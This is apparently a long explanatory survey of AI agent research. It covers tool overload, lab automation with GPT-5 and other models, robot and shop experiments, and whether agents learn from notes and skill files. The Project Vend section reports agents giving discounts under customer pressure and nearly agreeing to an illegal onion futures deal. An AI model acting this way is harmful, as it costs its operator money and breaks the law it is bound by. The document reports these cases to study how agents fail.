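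### Errors as the list of tools grows

An organization can connect hundreds of tools, and in the simplest arrangement the harness sends the model a description of every tool on every turn. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) examines this arrangement for cloud services, one of which has more than 921 tools. The descriptions of just 120 tools for managing private networks took up more than 166,000 tokens for some models. Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the request with 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds with 180. As the descriptions took up more of the context, models chose unsuitable tools and wrote faulty requests more often, and the share of cases in which they called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent.

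Part of the problem is that large collections contain tools that look alike. Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, describe two tools named "get_all_countries" and "get_countries_list". The first is for general requests and the second for questions about investments, but their descriptions didn't make this clear, and the model chose the wrong one. In their tests at Oracle, models chose the right tool less often as the collection grew from 300 to 1,000 tools. Showing the model only the 20 most relevant tools reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, because the most relevant tools are often the easiest to confuse.

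*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also found that models confuse similar tools and sometimes choose a tool without considering what inputs it needs. Models had more trouble when a request only implied what the user wanted. A customer who asks for hotels "with good record", for example, expects the agent to sort hotels by review score.

Better tool descriptions can reduce failed calls. Ghoshal and colleagues had a language model analyze failed calls and rewrite both the general instructions and the tool descriptions. This raised the share of fully correct calls by 5 to 20 percent compared with other methods of improving prompts.

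Another remedy is to stop listing the tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compares a full list with *code mode*, in which the model writes code that calls the tools.

| Tools available | Full list: tasks completed | Full list: tokens per task | Code mode: tasks completed | Code mode: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90% | 87,460 | 100% | 4,677 |
| 200 | 90% | 163,969 | 90% | 10,390 |
| 2,000 | 0% | Exceeded the context | 90% | 14,255 |

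With only ten tasks, each run once, a difference of 10 points is a single task. The token savings and the failure at 2,000 tools are much clearer. A third design selected a few candidate tools before the model started. With 2,000 tools to choose from, the selection contained only 44 percent of the needed tools, so the agent completed only 40 percent of the tasks. It completed 90 percent once the harness let it switch quickly to code mode after a failed selection.

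Agents may also need fewer tools than an organization has. In EarthVerse, Cui and colleagues kept a library of 170 specialized operations but found that six general tools, including a text search, a file reader and Python, could express every investigation. In the earlier Era paper, the agents reached about 290 tools through three: one listed the company's systems, one described a chosen system's tools and one called a tool.

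### When the agent has to open the result

When a tool returns a long result, many harnesses save it to a file and give the model only a summary or a table of contents, from which it can open the parts it needs. In the water chemistry test, this lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 points compared with putting the report directly into the context. To isolate the effect more carefully for GPT-5.2, the researchers stopped its runs after the first successful simulation and continued each run both ways, so that the calculation was identical. GPT-5.2 then got 71.2 percent right with the report in its context and 61.8 percent with the table of contents. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable net loss.

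Zhang, Chundur and colleagues traced much of the loss to the models' choice of file. An agent can have the simulator write selected values to an additional file, which has more digits than the report. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the additional file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read the longer number, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose the option 2.750. With the table of contents, the three GPT models left the report unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs, while Sonnet rarely did.

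Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. When an instruction named the report as the authoritative source, the agents almost always opened it, and those that saw the right value answered correctly about 99 percent of the time. This instruction returned GPT-5.2 to its earlier accuracy and raised GPT-5.4's to 81.6 percent, about eight points higher than with either of the original arrangements. GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its loss. GPT-5.4 had also been leaving reports unopened all along, but with the table of contents its simulations produced the right value more often, which hid the effect on its final score.

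The agent had access to the correct result in both arrangements, and in the replay of GPT-5.2 even the calculation was the same. The manufacturer could have a similar problem if its agent made a working copy of the price list and later read prices from that copy instead of the contract.

### Do weaker or stronger models gain more?

A tool can make up for a weak model's shortcomings, but a strong model is better at using it. In *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5-mini, with and without OpenTools, a collection of 42 tools. The scores below are for an agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

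| Task group | GPT-4o-mini, without and with tools | GPT-5-mini, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Images and puzzles | 45.4%, 69.0% | 74.4%, 79.9% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 43.8%, 59.0% | 83.6%, 85.3% |
| Science | 46.5%, 53.4% | 80.2%, 79.9% |
| Medicine | 43.6%, 57.6% | 69.6%, 71.5% |
| Agent tasks (GAIA) | 5.5%, 28.5% | 21.4%, 55.9% |
| Average | 42.2%, 58.2% | 73.5%, 78.1% |

On average, tools raised the weaker model's score by 16 points and the stronger model's by less than 5. The stronger model already answered most of the science questions correctly, and tools slightly lowered its score on them. An older collection of 13 tools lowered it by 4.5 points.

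GAIA shows a different pattern. Both models did badly on its web-search questions without tools. Tools raised the stronger model's score by 34.5 points and the weaker model's by 23, so the stronger model gained more correct answers. In log-odds, the weaker model gained more (1.9 against 1.5) because it started so close to zero.

The gains may be somewhat larger than an organization would see, because Dang and colleagues chose a suitable subset of tools for each kind of task, and some of the tools are highly specialized, such as maze solvers. An organization's agent would often have to choose the tools itself.

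The Era results are closer to those on GAIA than to those on the science questions. Every model tested did badly without code. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 1, 0 and 1 answers right without code, and 22, 8 and 0 with it. GPT-6 Astra gained fewer answers than Sol only because it had already got 8 right without code. A test without the Python tool would have been almost no guide to how far apart these models would be with it.

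When a company replaces its model but leaves its access unchanged, the gain also depends on which tools are already connected. Replacing Luna with Sol would have added one correct answer in the harness without code and 14 in the one with code. A company that connected a code tool to a model that could barely use it might see little change for months, then a large one as soon as it installed a better model.

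## What laboratory equipment, robots and spending authority add

A script can find every outdated price in the valve manufacturer's records, but it cannot determine whether a new type of valve leaks under pressure if nobody has tested one. If the company connected an agent to a test bench, the agent could test the valve and find out. The bench would be an actuator, like the bank account from which the agent pays the supplier.

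Actuators can produce information that exists nowhere in text. The output of a script or simulator follows from existing records or equations, even if nobody has worked it out yet. The result of a pressure test also depends on how the metal behaves, so a better search engine could not supply it.

This information arrives slowly. An agent can query a database in seconds, but a supplier may take days to accept an order and weeks to deliver it. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that run around the clock, which avoids idle nights and weekends but doesn't speed up chemical reactions. If each experiment takes 20 hours and depends on the one before, a laboratory can run at most about 440 a year, no matter how fast the model is.

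Some effects of actuators are also permanent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, whereas a false statement in text is merely undesirable. Similarly, once an agent has placed an order, the company can cancel it only on terms that the supplier or the law allows.

### The closed loop

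A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. One round goes as follows.

1. The model or another program proposes a set of experiments.
2. Checking software rejects any that the equipment cannot carry out.
3. Robots run the rest.
4. Instruments measure the results.
5. The results go back to the model, which revises its hypotheses and proposes the next set.

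An AI system can operate laboratory equipment through the same tool-call loop it would use to query a database, and the loop doesn't require a language model. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes AlphaFlow, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to explore multi-step chemical processes. Coscientist, a 2023 system, was an early example of a language model that planned chemistry experiments and ran them on real equipment.

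When a language model runs experiments, another program may still choose them. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports a project in which researchers told an agent to improve the accuracy of a liquid-dispensing robot in 60 trials. The agent set up and ran the trials through MCP, but Bayesian optimization guided the choice of settings for each one. This statistical method uses past trials to estimate which settings are most worth trying. The project is evidence that a model can operate a laboratory from plain instructions, but not that it is good at choosing experiments.

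According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, a laboratory or factory typically needs weeks or months to integrate its hardware, because most devices don't communicate with each other. The standard is a shared specification that lets agents operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog post, observes that in all four published pilots the agent produced a fixed script, which then ran without it. A laboratory that works this way keeps the gain even if it removes the agent, so the gain adds little to the agent's position.

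### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein

In the best-documented case, researchers connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months, all with the same fluorescent protein.

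GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, along with controls. Because some designs failed the software check, the team had the model produce twice as many as were needed. Robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, which indicates how much protein it contains. Each round was slow, so the laboratory tested thousands of recipes at a time.

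| Step | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 designed recipes with no earlier results | A starting point |
| 1 | 32 | Results from Step 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of which GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | Internet, a computer, analysis software, a rival laboratory's paper, more detailed data, better cell extract and DNA | A jump in both |
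| 4 | 62 | No major change | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | Scoring of designs against a list of criteria from experts | Similar cost, much higher yield |

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, set by a laboratory led by Michael Jewett.

GPT-5's designs for the 480 plates had basic faults that the software check missed in only two cases. On one plate, the model had converted units wrongly, so every well contained only two sugars and made no protein. On the other, it had tried to use less of a required ingredient to make room for more of the other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then changed the check to block the second error.

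People chose the problem, wrote the robots' protocols, bought the extra ingredients, and prepared and loaded the materials. When copies of the same recipe gave very different results in Step 0, staff changed several of the stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from these tests. The same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein on the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and that other proteins may not show the same improvement.

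### Where the 40 percent came from

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. Jewett's recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams. The new recipe made 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The mixture therefore became 23 percent cheaper and made 27 percent more protein.

GPT-5 wasn't solely responsible for the cheaper mixture. In Jewett's recipe, cell extract and DNA accounted for over 90 percent of the cost, and everything else came to about $144 per litre. Even if everything else had been free, that would have saved only $144 of the $393 difference, so at least $249 must have come from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocol, which by default gave every reaction the same amounts of both. The recipes still had to produce a high yield from the smaller amounts, so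 the model may have contributed to this saving too.

The comparison with Jewett's record also has weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took his figures from his laboratory's report and did not make his recipe themselves, so differences in materials or technique could account for part of the gap. They also tried more than 29,000 recipes, compared with 1,231 in the earlier work, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

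Testing more recipes tends to produce a better winner, even if the recipes aren't chosen well. If their quality followed a bell curve and they were picked at random, the best of 1,231 would be about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 29,527 about 4.1. Real recipes aren't picked at random, and their quality probably doesn't follow a bell curve, but the calculation shows how robots could improve the result by testing more recipes, without a better model.

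The jump in Step 3 is also hard to explain, because the model received new tools, new reading and better materials all at once. According to Buntz, Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own and found it difficult to know how much his published work had helped. The earlier steps provide better evidence of GPT-5's contribution. Before it had Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing one group of expensive ingredients with cheaper related ones, a change that was central to his own cost reduction.

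A condition without laboratory access could not be scored, because nobody could have told whether a recipe worked. The closest substitute is Step 0, in which GPT-5 had no results to learn from. But Step 0 still benefited from the equipment, because the robots tested 7,502 recipes, which made it possible to pick out the best.

A cleaner experiment would use the same robots and materials throughout and compare recipes from three sources: GPT-5 with the earlier results, GPT-5 without them, and an ordinary optimization program. Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with and without the results, which would measure the value of laboratory feedback, or compare GPT-5 with the program, which would measure what the language model adds.

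### A chemist's idea and a laboratory's verdict

A later project shows more clearly what the model contributed. Molecule.one, a chemistry company, has an automated laboratory and its own AI system, both called Maria. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the two companies connected the laboratory and the AI system to GPT-5.4 with the broad goal of improving one of several important reactions.

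The combined system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. One was to add a mild oxidant, TEMPO, to a reaction that joins carbon and nitrogen atoms in drug molecules. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 percent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, the additive improved the yield for 11 of them.

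The evidence that the additive works is stronger than the evidence for a 40 percent saving on protein, because the same laboratory compared reactions with and without the additive. GPT-5.4 also proposed the idea before any of the experiments, so it cannot have come from the robots. The laboratory contributed by testing which ideas were right. Its experiments supported three of the four proposals and disproved the fourth, which both the system and the chemists had considered worth testing.

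The project did not compare the model's proposals with those of chemists working alone, so it is unclear whether the model's ideas were better. People also wrote the prompts, corrected the experimental plans and helped prepare materials. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the other oxidants in the test.

Molecule.one then repeated the approach with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* claims that the system conceived and validated a new chemical process in 31 days. A Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, gives a fuller account based partly on a TechCrunch interview.

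Gemini and Maria took three days to propose a way to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the remaining parts. Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. Almost all of them failed. The chemists analyzed the products and found that two starting materials, present in nearly every experiment, reacted with each other. One experiment without that pair had worked. Gemini and Maria planned a second round with a replacement, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final test of the whole process in a single vessel, six of seven attempts succeeded.

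Neither the chemists nor the AI system had predicted the unwanted reaction. Only an actuator can provide this kind of information, and the improvement between rounds is good evidence of its value, since the model was the same in both. But the improvement also depended on chemists, who worked out what had gone wrong and ran some further experiments of their own before handing the work back.

### People and models at the same controls

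A laboratory is an unusually orderly place for a machine to work. GPT-5 only had to fill in recipes, because Ginkgo's protocols already specified how the robots would move every plate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory can be highly integrated but mechanically narrow. A robot that fetches things in a home or office has to deal with doors, furniture and people who move unpredictably.

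*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can direct such a robot. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical work. The robot has to help when somebody asks it to pass the butter, a job the researchers divided into five smaller tasks. Robots of this kind often use a language model to decide what to do and a second model to control the detailed movements. The benchmark tests only the language model's part.

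The best language models scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. The models did worst at planning a route with several stages and at understanding what the people around the robot expected.

In *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the human participants steered the robot from a computer, exactly as a model would. They were limited to the robot's eyes and hands, so the 55-point gap is due to the operator. A better robot might have raised both scores, but this one was already good enough for people to get nearly perfect results.

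The test dates from October 2025. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, so 40 percent is probably too low for current models. At the time, though, a company would have gotten far less from this robot with the best model controlling it than with a person at the same controls.

### Running a shop

When an agent has spending authority, its decisions make or lose money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic published accounts of the first phase in June 2025 and the second in December 2025.

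In the first phase, which lasted about a month, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers on the office chat system. It asked Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves because it had no robot arm. The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts when customers pressed for them.

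For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer records system, a better web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now create payment links, which let it collect money before ordering an item. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Some of the improvement is clearly connected to the tools. An agent that sees the purchase price is less likely to sell below it, and one that collects payment first cannot be left with an unpaid order. Anthropic also found it particularly useful to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, a change in procedure that required neither more authority nor a better model.

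Greater authority without better judgment helped much less. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell sharply, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, which may be why they tended to make similar mistakes. They were also ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

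The effect of the newer models is harder to identify. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been better than Sonnet 3.7 at resisting customers who wanted a bargain, but Anthropic changed the tools, the procedures and the model within the same few months. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have needed to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or a newer model with the old ones. The customers changed too, since employees who had already obtained free goods from Claudius knew which arguments to try. A simulated business, such as the year-long ones in the benchmark AhaBench, avoids this problem because researchers can restart it with a different model and the same customers.

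## Whether agents improve by keeping notes and skills from past work

A company would rather have an agent that remembers last month's mistakes than one that loses what it learned, as happens when an experimenter restarts a simulated shop. The maintainers in METR's comparison worked much faster than outsiders with the same files, probably in large part because they already knew the project. An agent's weights stay the same while it works, so it can become familiar with a company only if it, or the software around it, records what it learned and puts that back into the context later.

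### Five steps from an episode to a better result

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, expresses this kind of learning as a formula. Let *θ* be an agent's weights, *s* the notes and other files it keeps, and *e* new experience, such as a log of its tool calls and somebody's comments on the result. An update rule *U* produces the next version of the weights and files:

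(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

If a developer retrains the model on usage data, *θ* changes, but if the agent's weights are fixed, only its files change and *θ*′ equals *θ*. Suppose the valve manufacturer's agent disputes an invoice, and the supplier replies that the contract applies the price on the day of delivery. Learning from this reply takes five steps.

1. The harness records the episode, including the files the agent opened and the supplier's reply.
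2. The model reads the record and extracts a lesson, which is to check the delivery date before disputing a price.
3. The harness stores the lesson in a memory or a skill file.
4. When another price difference comes up, the harness or the model retrieves the lesson.
5. The model applies it to the new invoice.

Every step in learning from past work can fail. If the agent approves a wrong invoice and nobody notices, the record looks like a success. The model may also draw the wrong lesson, for example that this supplier's invoices are always right. A stored lesson can become outdated when the company and the supplier sign a new contract. Retrieval can miss the lesson or return one about a different kind of case. The model may also apply one supplier's delivery-date pricing rule to a second supplier whose contract fixes the price on the day of the order.

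Skill files have a common format that leaves much of the retrieval to the model. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. It loads the full instructions if it judges them useful, then opens any scripts or reference documents that come with them. The agent may therefore never load a good lesson if its description is vague.

### Patel's argument and a reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers learning on the job the main thing that language models lack. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he argues that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A model starts every session at the same level, and its user can do little about that except rewrite the prompt. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone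 by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which would not work however good the notes were.

He accepts that a model can pick up a user's preferences during a long session. But the model loses that understanding when the session ends, and he doubts that a written summary can reliably preserve it in work other than programming.

The argument depends on the claims that much of an employee's value comes from learning on the job and that text cannot carry this learning from one session to the next. METR's comparison and the study of heart surgeons at several hospitals both support the first claim.

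One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Much of what a new accounts clerk learns in the first month is easy to write down, such as which supplier announces price increases under an odd heading and who approves large payments. The saxophone analogy exaggerates how much the notes would leave out, because a saxophonist's skill is mostly in the hands and breath. Every copy of an agent can also read its notes the same day, which is an advantage over an employee's memory. Anthropic introduced skill files a few months after Patel's essay, and memory has since become a standard part of many harnesses.

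The reply would be right if agents with notes did better than the same agents without notes. To match a human employee, agents with notes would also have to keep improving as the notes accumulated.

### Skill files written by experts and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two of the five steps by giving agents good instructions that someone else had written. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with skill files that experts wrote for a whole class of problems, and the researchers rejected files that gave away the answer to a particular task. A program checks whether each attempt passes.

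Across 18 combinations of model and harness, expert-written skill files raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In an additional condition, tested on three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skill files and then solved the task with only those.

| Model and harness | Success without skill files | Change with expert-written files | Change with self-written files |
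|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The logs suggest three causes of the losses. Agents sometimes didn't load the files they had written, writing the files took effort away from the task, and some files contained errors stated as fact.

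These agents wrote their files before they attempted the task, so they had no experience to learn from. Everything in the files came from the model's weights, and writing down a procedure the model has already learned helps little. The result is strong evidence against untested self-written instructions, but little evidence about whether agents can learn from experience. Model-written AGENTS.md files had a similar but smaller effect.

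The measured gains from expert-written skill files are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. They also did not test irrelevant text of the same length as a control.

Expert-written files raised the success rate most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which models' training probably covers better. Compact and standard-length files raised it by 19.0 and 21.5 points, and the most comprehensive ones by only 0.7, although different tasks had files of different lengths. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the success rate, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases the researchers examined, the file prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or directed the agent to software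 it couldn't debug.

### What testing adds

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents test and revise their skill files. The agent tries practice tasks with the current file and reads the logs to see why it failed. It then writes one or two revised versions and tries those. A separate reviewer, which sees the evidence but not the agent's reasoning, rejects versions that are unusable, that change nothing of substance or that the agent never loads. The agent then chooses a version to continue from, or stops. It can write up to four revised versions of each file.

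The instructions for this procedure are also a skill file. Before the main test, the agent used the procedure to improve those instructions, which were scored by how much the resulting task files raised performance. Tao and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, although the model's weights never change.

They tested the resulting files on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness.

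| Source of the skill file | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No file | 45.5% |
| Agent, without testing | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-writing tool | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method that revises a file over two rounds | 54.5% |
| Agent, with testing and the original procedure | 55.9% |
| Human experts | 56.4% |
| Agent, with testing and the improved procedure | 60.7% |

Most of the difference came from practice and testing. Files that an agent had tested and revised with the original procedure scored 13.0 points higher than untested ones, and the improved procedure added another 4.8 points. Tao and colleagues attribute the extra gain to a stricter standard of evidence. The agent now accepts a fix only if a new attempt makes progress on the failure the fix was meant to correct, whereas before it was enough for the revised file to mention the problem.

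The refined files' lead over the expert-written ones depends heavily on five mathematics tasks, on which agents scored 92 percent with the refined files and 40 percent with the expert-written ones. Without those tasks, the lead falls from 4.3 points to about 1.3. The expert-written files were well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6 to 51.4 percent), natural science (67.1 to 57.1) and finance (37.8 to 26.7). In finance, agents did slightly worse with the refined files than with no file at all.

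A plausible explanation is that testing can correct a faulty procedure but cannot easily supply a professional rule that the model never learned. With the refined files, the agent succeeded in only 29.2 percent of attempts at tasks it had never solved alone but had solved at least 40 percent of the time with expert-written files. It also succeeded in 30.5 percent of attempts at tasks it had failed both alone and with the expert-written files, so practice taught it some things the experts had left out.

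The comparison between experts and agents is not fair, because the experts wrote their files for general use and could not tune them on practice tasks. The scores also can't be compared directly with the original SkillsBench results, because Tao and colleagues counted any attempt with a positive reward as a success.

More practice helped further on some tasks. The success rate was 12.5 percent without a file, 47.5 percent when the agent could write one revised version and 82.5 percent when it could write eight. The researchers chose these tasks because the procedure already worked well on them, so the increase would probably be smaller on others.

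Refining one file took an average of 8.7 million tokens of input, which a company could justify for a task that comes up every day. The procedure also requires a program that can separate good results from bad ones. The valve manufacturer could easily use such a program to test a script that adds up invoices. Advice on when to dispute a price would be much harder to test, because the company may not learn for months whether a dispute was justified.

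### Lessons that reach the wrong task

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how a lesson from one kind of work affects performance on another kind. Their agent repaired small programs from nine families, each with its own kind of fault, such as mistakes at the boundaries of a range or in the order of items. In each of twelve rounds, the agent repaired four programs, and the same model then proposed a new instruction of up to 360 characters. The instruction entered memory only if it improved results on four further programs without clearly harming results on families from earlier rounds.

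One version of the agent used a shared instruction for every program, a second kept a separate instruction for each family, and a third never updated its initial instruction. The researchers ran all three on 27 streams of tasks, with the families in random order, and scored them on hidden tests after every round.

| Memory | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Separate instruction for each family | 0.848 |
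| No updating | 0.793 |
| One shared instruction | 0.785 |

Separate memory scored 0.063 higher than shared memory and 0.055 higher than no updating. Shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than no updating, a difference small enough to be chance.

Eight other streams, which all began with boundary faults, show the cause of the interference more clearly. The first instruction that entered memory raised the score on boundary faults by 0.398. When the agent used the same instruction for everything, its score fell by 0.461 on one family, by 0.234 on another and by smaller amounts on two more. The test before storage could not have detected this, because the agent had not yet encountered those families.

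A wrong lesson can also be worse than none. When the researchers gave the agent another family's instruction, it scored 0.686 on a final set of tests, compared with 0.764 with its initial instruction and 0.862 with the right one. In the main test, labels showed the agent which family each program belonged to. When software had to guess the family instead, separate memory lost most of its advantage, and the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Invoice queries don't arrive with such labels, so a company's agent would have to decide whether a lesson about one supplier applies to the next.

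The agent with separate memory improved by covering new families. It stored 63 instructions over the 27 streams. It returned 17 times to a family for which it already had an instruction, but it never found a replacement that passed the test.

The strictness of the test may explain part of this. Under a looser test, the agent stored 287 instructions. At least 44 of them must have replaced earlier ones, since 27 streams with nine families each have room for only 243 first entries. The agent's final score rose to 0.953, although 11 of the instructions lowered the next hidden score. A company would have to decide how many bad lessons to accept in return for faster learning.

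A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.914 with separate memory and 0.909 with no updating, a difference that could be chance. That model was already good at the repairs, so it had less to learn. The correct repair for each family stayed the same throughout, so no stored lesson could become outdated. In a company, contracts, prices and staff change, so a lesson that was right when the agent stored it can become wrong.

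### Gains that level off

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on simple household tasks helps agents with harder ones. At each step, the agent sees a picture of a simulated home and chooses an action from a list. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, takes at least six steps, and an advanced task, such as tidying a room, takes at least twelve. The researchers paired two models with four harnesses.

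The agents completed between 3 and 12 percent of the advanced tasks without practice, and between 16 and 52 percent after practicing on two related basic tasks. On average, success rose from 7.9 percent to 34.8 percent when the agent had the full record of its practice in context, and to 30.3 percent when it had only a summary it had written itself. These summaries helped, unlike the self-written files in SkillsBench, and a likely reason is that the agents wrote them after practicing.

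The effect of summarizing varied a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra in the Codex harness succeeded 52 percent of the time with the full record and 26 percent with a summary of it. In the Hermes harness, the same model succeeded 16 percent of the time with the full record and 34 percent with the summary.

A single practice task produced a large gain, and further tasks brought no consistent improvement. This may be partly because the most useful lesson was how the simulator works. For example, an agent has to walk to an object and look at it before picking it up, and one demonstration is enough to teach that. A new employee also learns some things in a single morning, such as how to log in to the accounting system, but keeps learning about the company's suppliers for years.

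### A head start that disappears

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, studied agents that build predictive models from data, for example to forecast electricity use. Each agent worked through three to five related tasks in sequence, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks, while another started every task with an empty workspace. Everything else was the same, so the difference in their performance measures the value of the first copy's experience.

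All five agents with experience found good solutions sooner. On a 100-point measure of how good their solutions were and how early they found them, they gained between 3.0 and 21.3 points. Their final results changed much less, by between −0.9 and +7.6 points. Agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

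Experience mainly helped the agents start sooner or with a better first solution. Kimi K3, for instance, produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent with experience kept an advantage, so there is no evidence that experience made the agents better at improving a solution.

A head start can still be valuable to a company, because an agent that settles each invoice query in half the time saves money even if its answers are no better. But Patel's employee learns to work better as well as faster, and among the agents only Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a clear gain in the quality of its final results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results without experience, did slightly worse with it on average.

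The study contains some evidence of growth. On three series of artificial tasks, which reused the same underlying data, four of the five agents had a larger search advantage on every later task than on the first. However, most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and each of these series had only five tasks.

Qin and colleagues also found that experience misled some agents, which applied a lesson from an earlier task too broadly and stopped looking for alternatives. In another experiment, agents started each task with only short notes from either the same series of tasks or an unrelated one. For three of the four models, notes from the same series improved the first solution but made the search less efficient, and they did not reliably improve the final result.

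### Solved puzzles and a simulated year

In *AhaBench* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues separate several things an agent might learn from experience. One part uses mystery stories, in which the agent can ask up to 20 questions to work out what happened. It gets a score out of 100 based on its explanation and how efficiently it asked questions. The researchers compared the agent's first attempt at a story with its attempt at the same story after it had worked through six others and seen their solutions.

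Only one of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, clearly benefited. Its score rose 12.57 points, from 24.49 to 37.06. Three others gained between 2.80 and 5.93 points and one lost 3.84, but all four changes could be due to chance.

The models scored much higher earlier in the series, when they received hints as part of a model dialogue about the same story they had to solve. The later drop is therefore not evidence that they forgot what they had learned. The comparison also measures the effect of six stories at a single point, so it cannot show whether sixty would help more.

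Another part of the benchmark tests what a useful record should contain. The agent attempts a computational problem, receives either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code, and then solves a related problem. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 percent of the related problems after receiving the explanation and code, and 6 percent after the answer alone. Across the seven models tested, the gap ranged from 32 to 90 percentage points. A company would therefore give its agent much more to learn from if it logged how a clerk resolved the difficult invoices as well as which invoices the agent got right.

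In the third part, each agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. The researchers compared each agent's daily earnings at the beginning and end of the year in a version without unexpected incidents.

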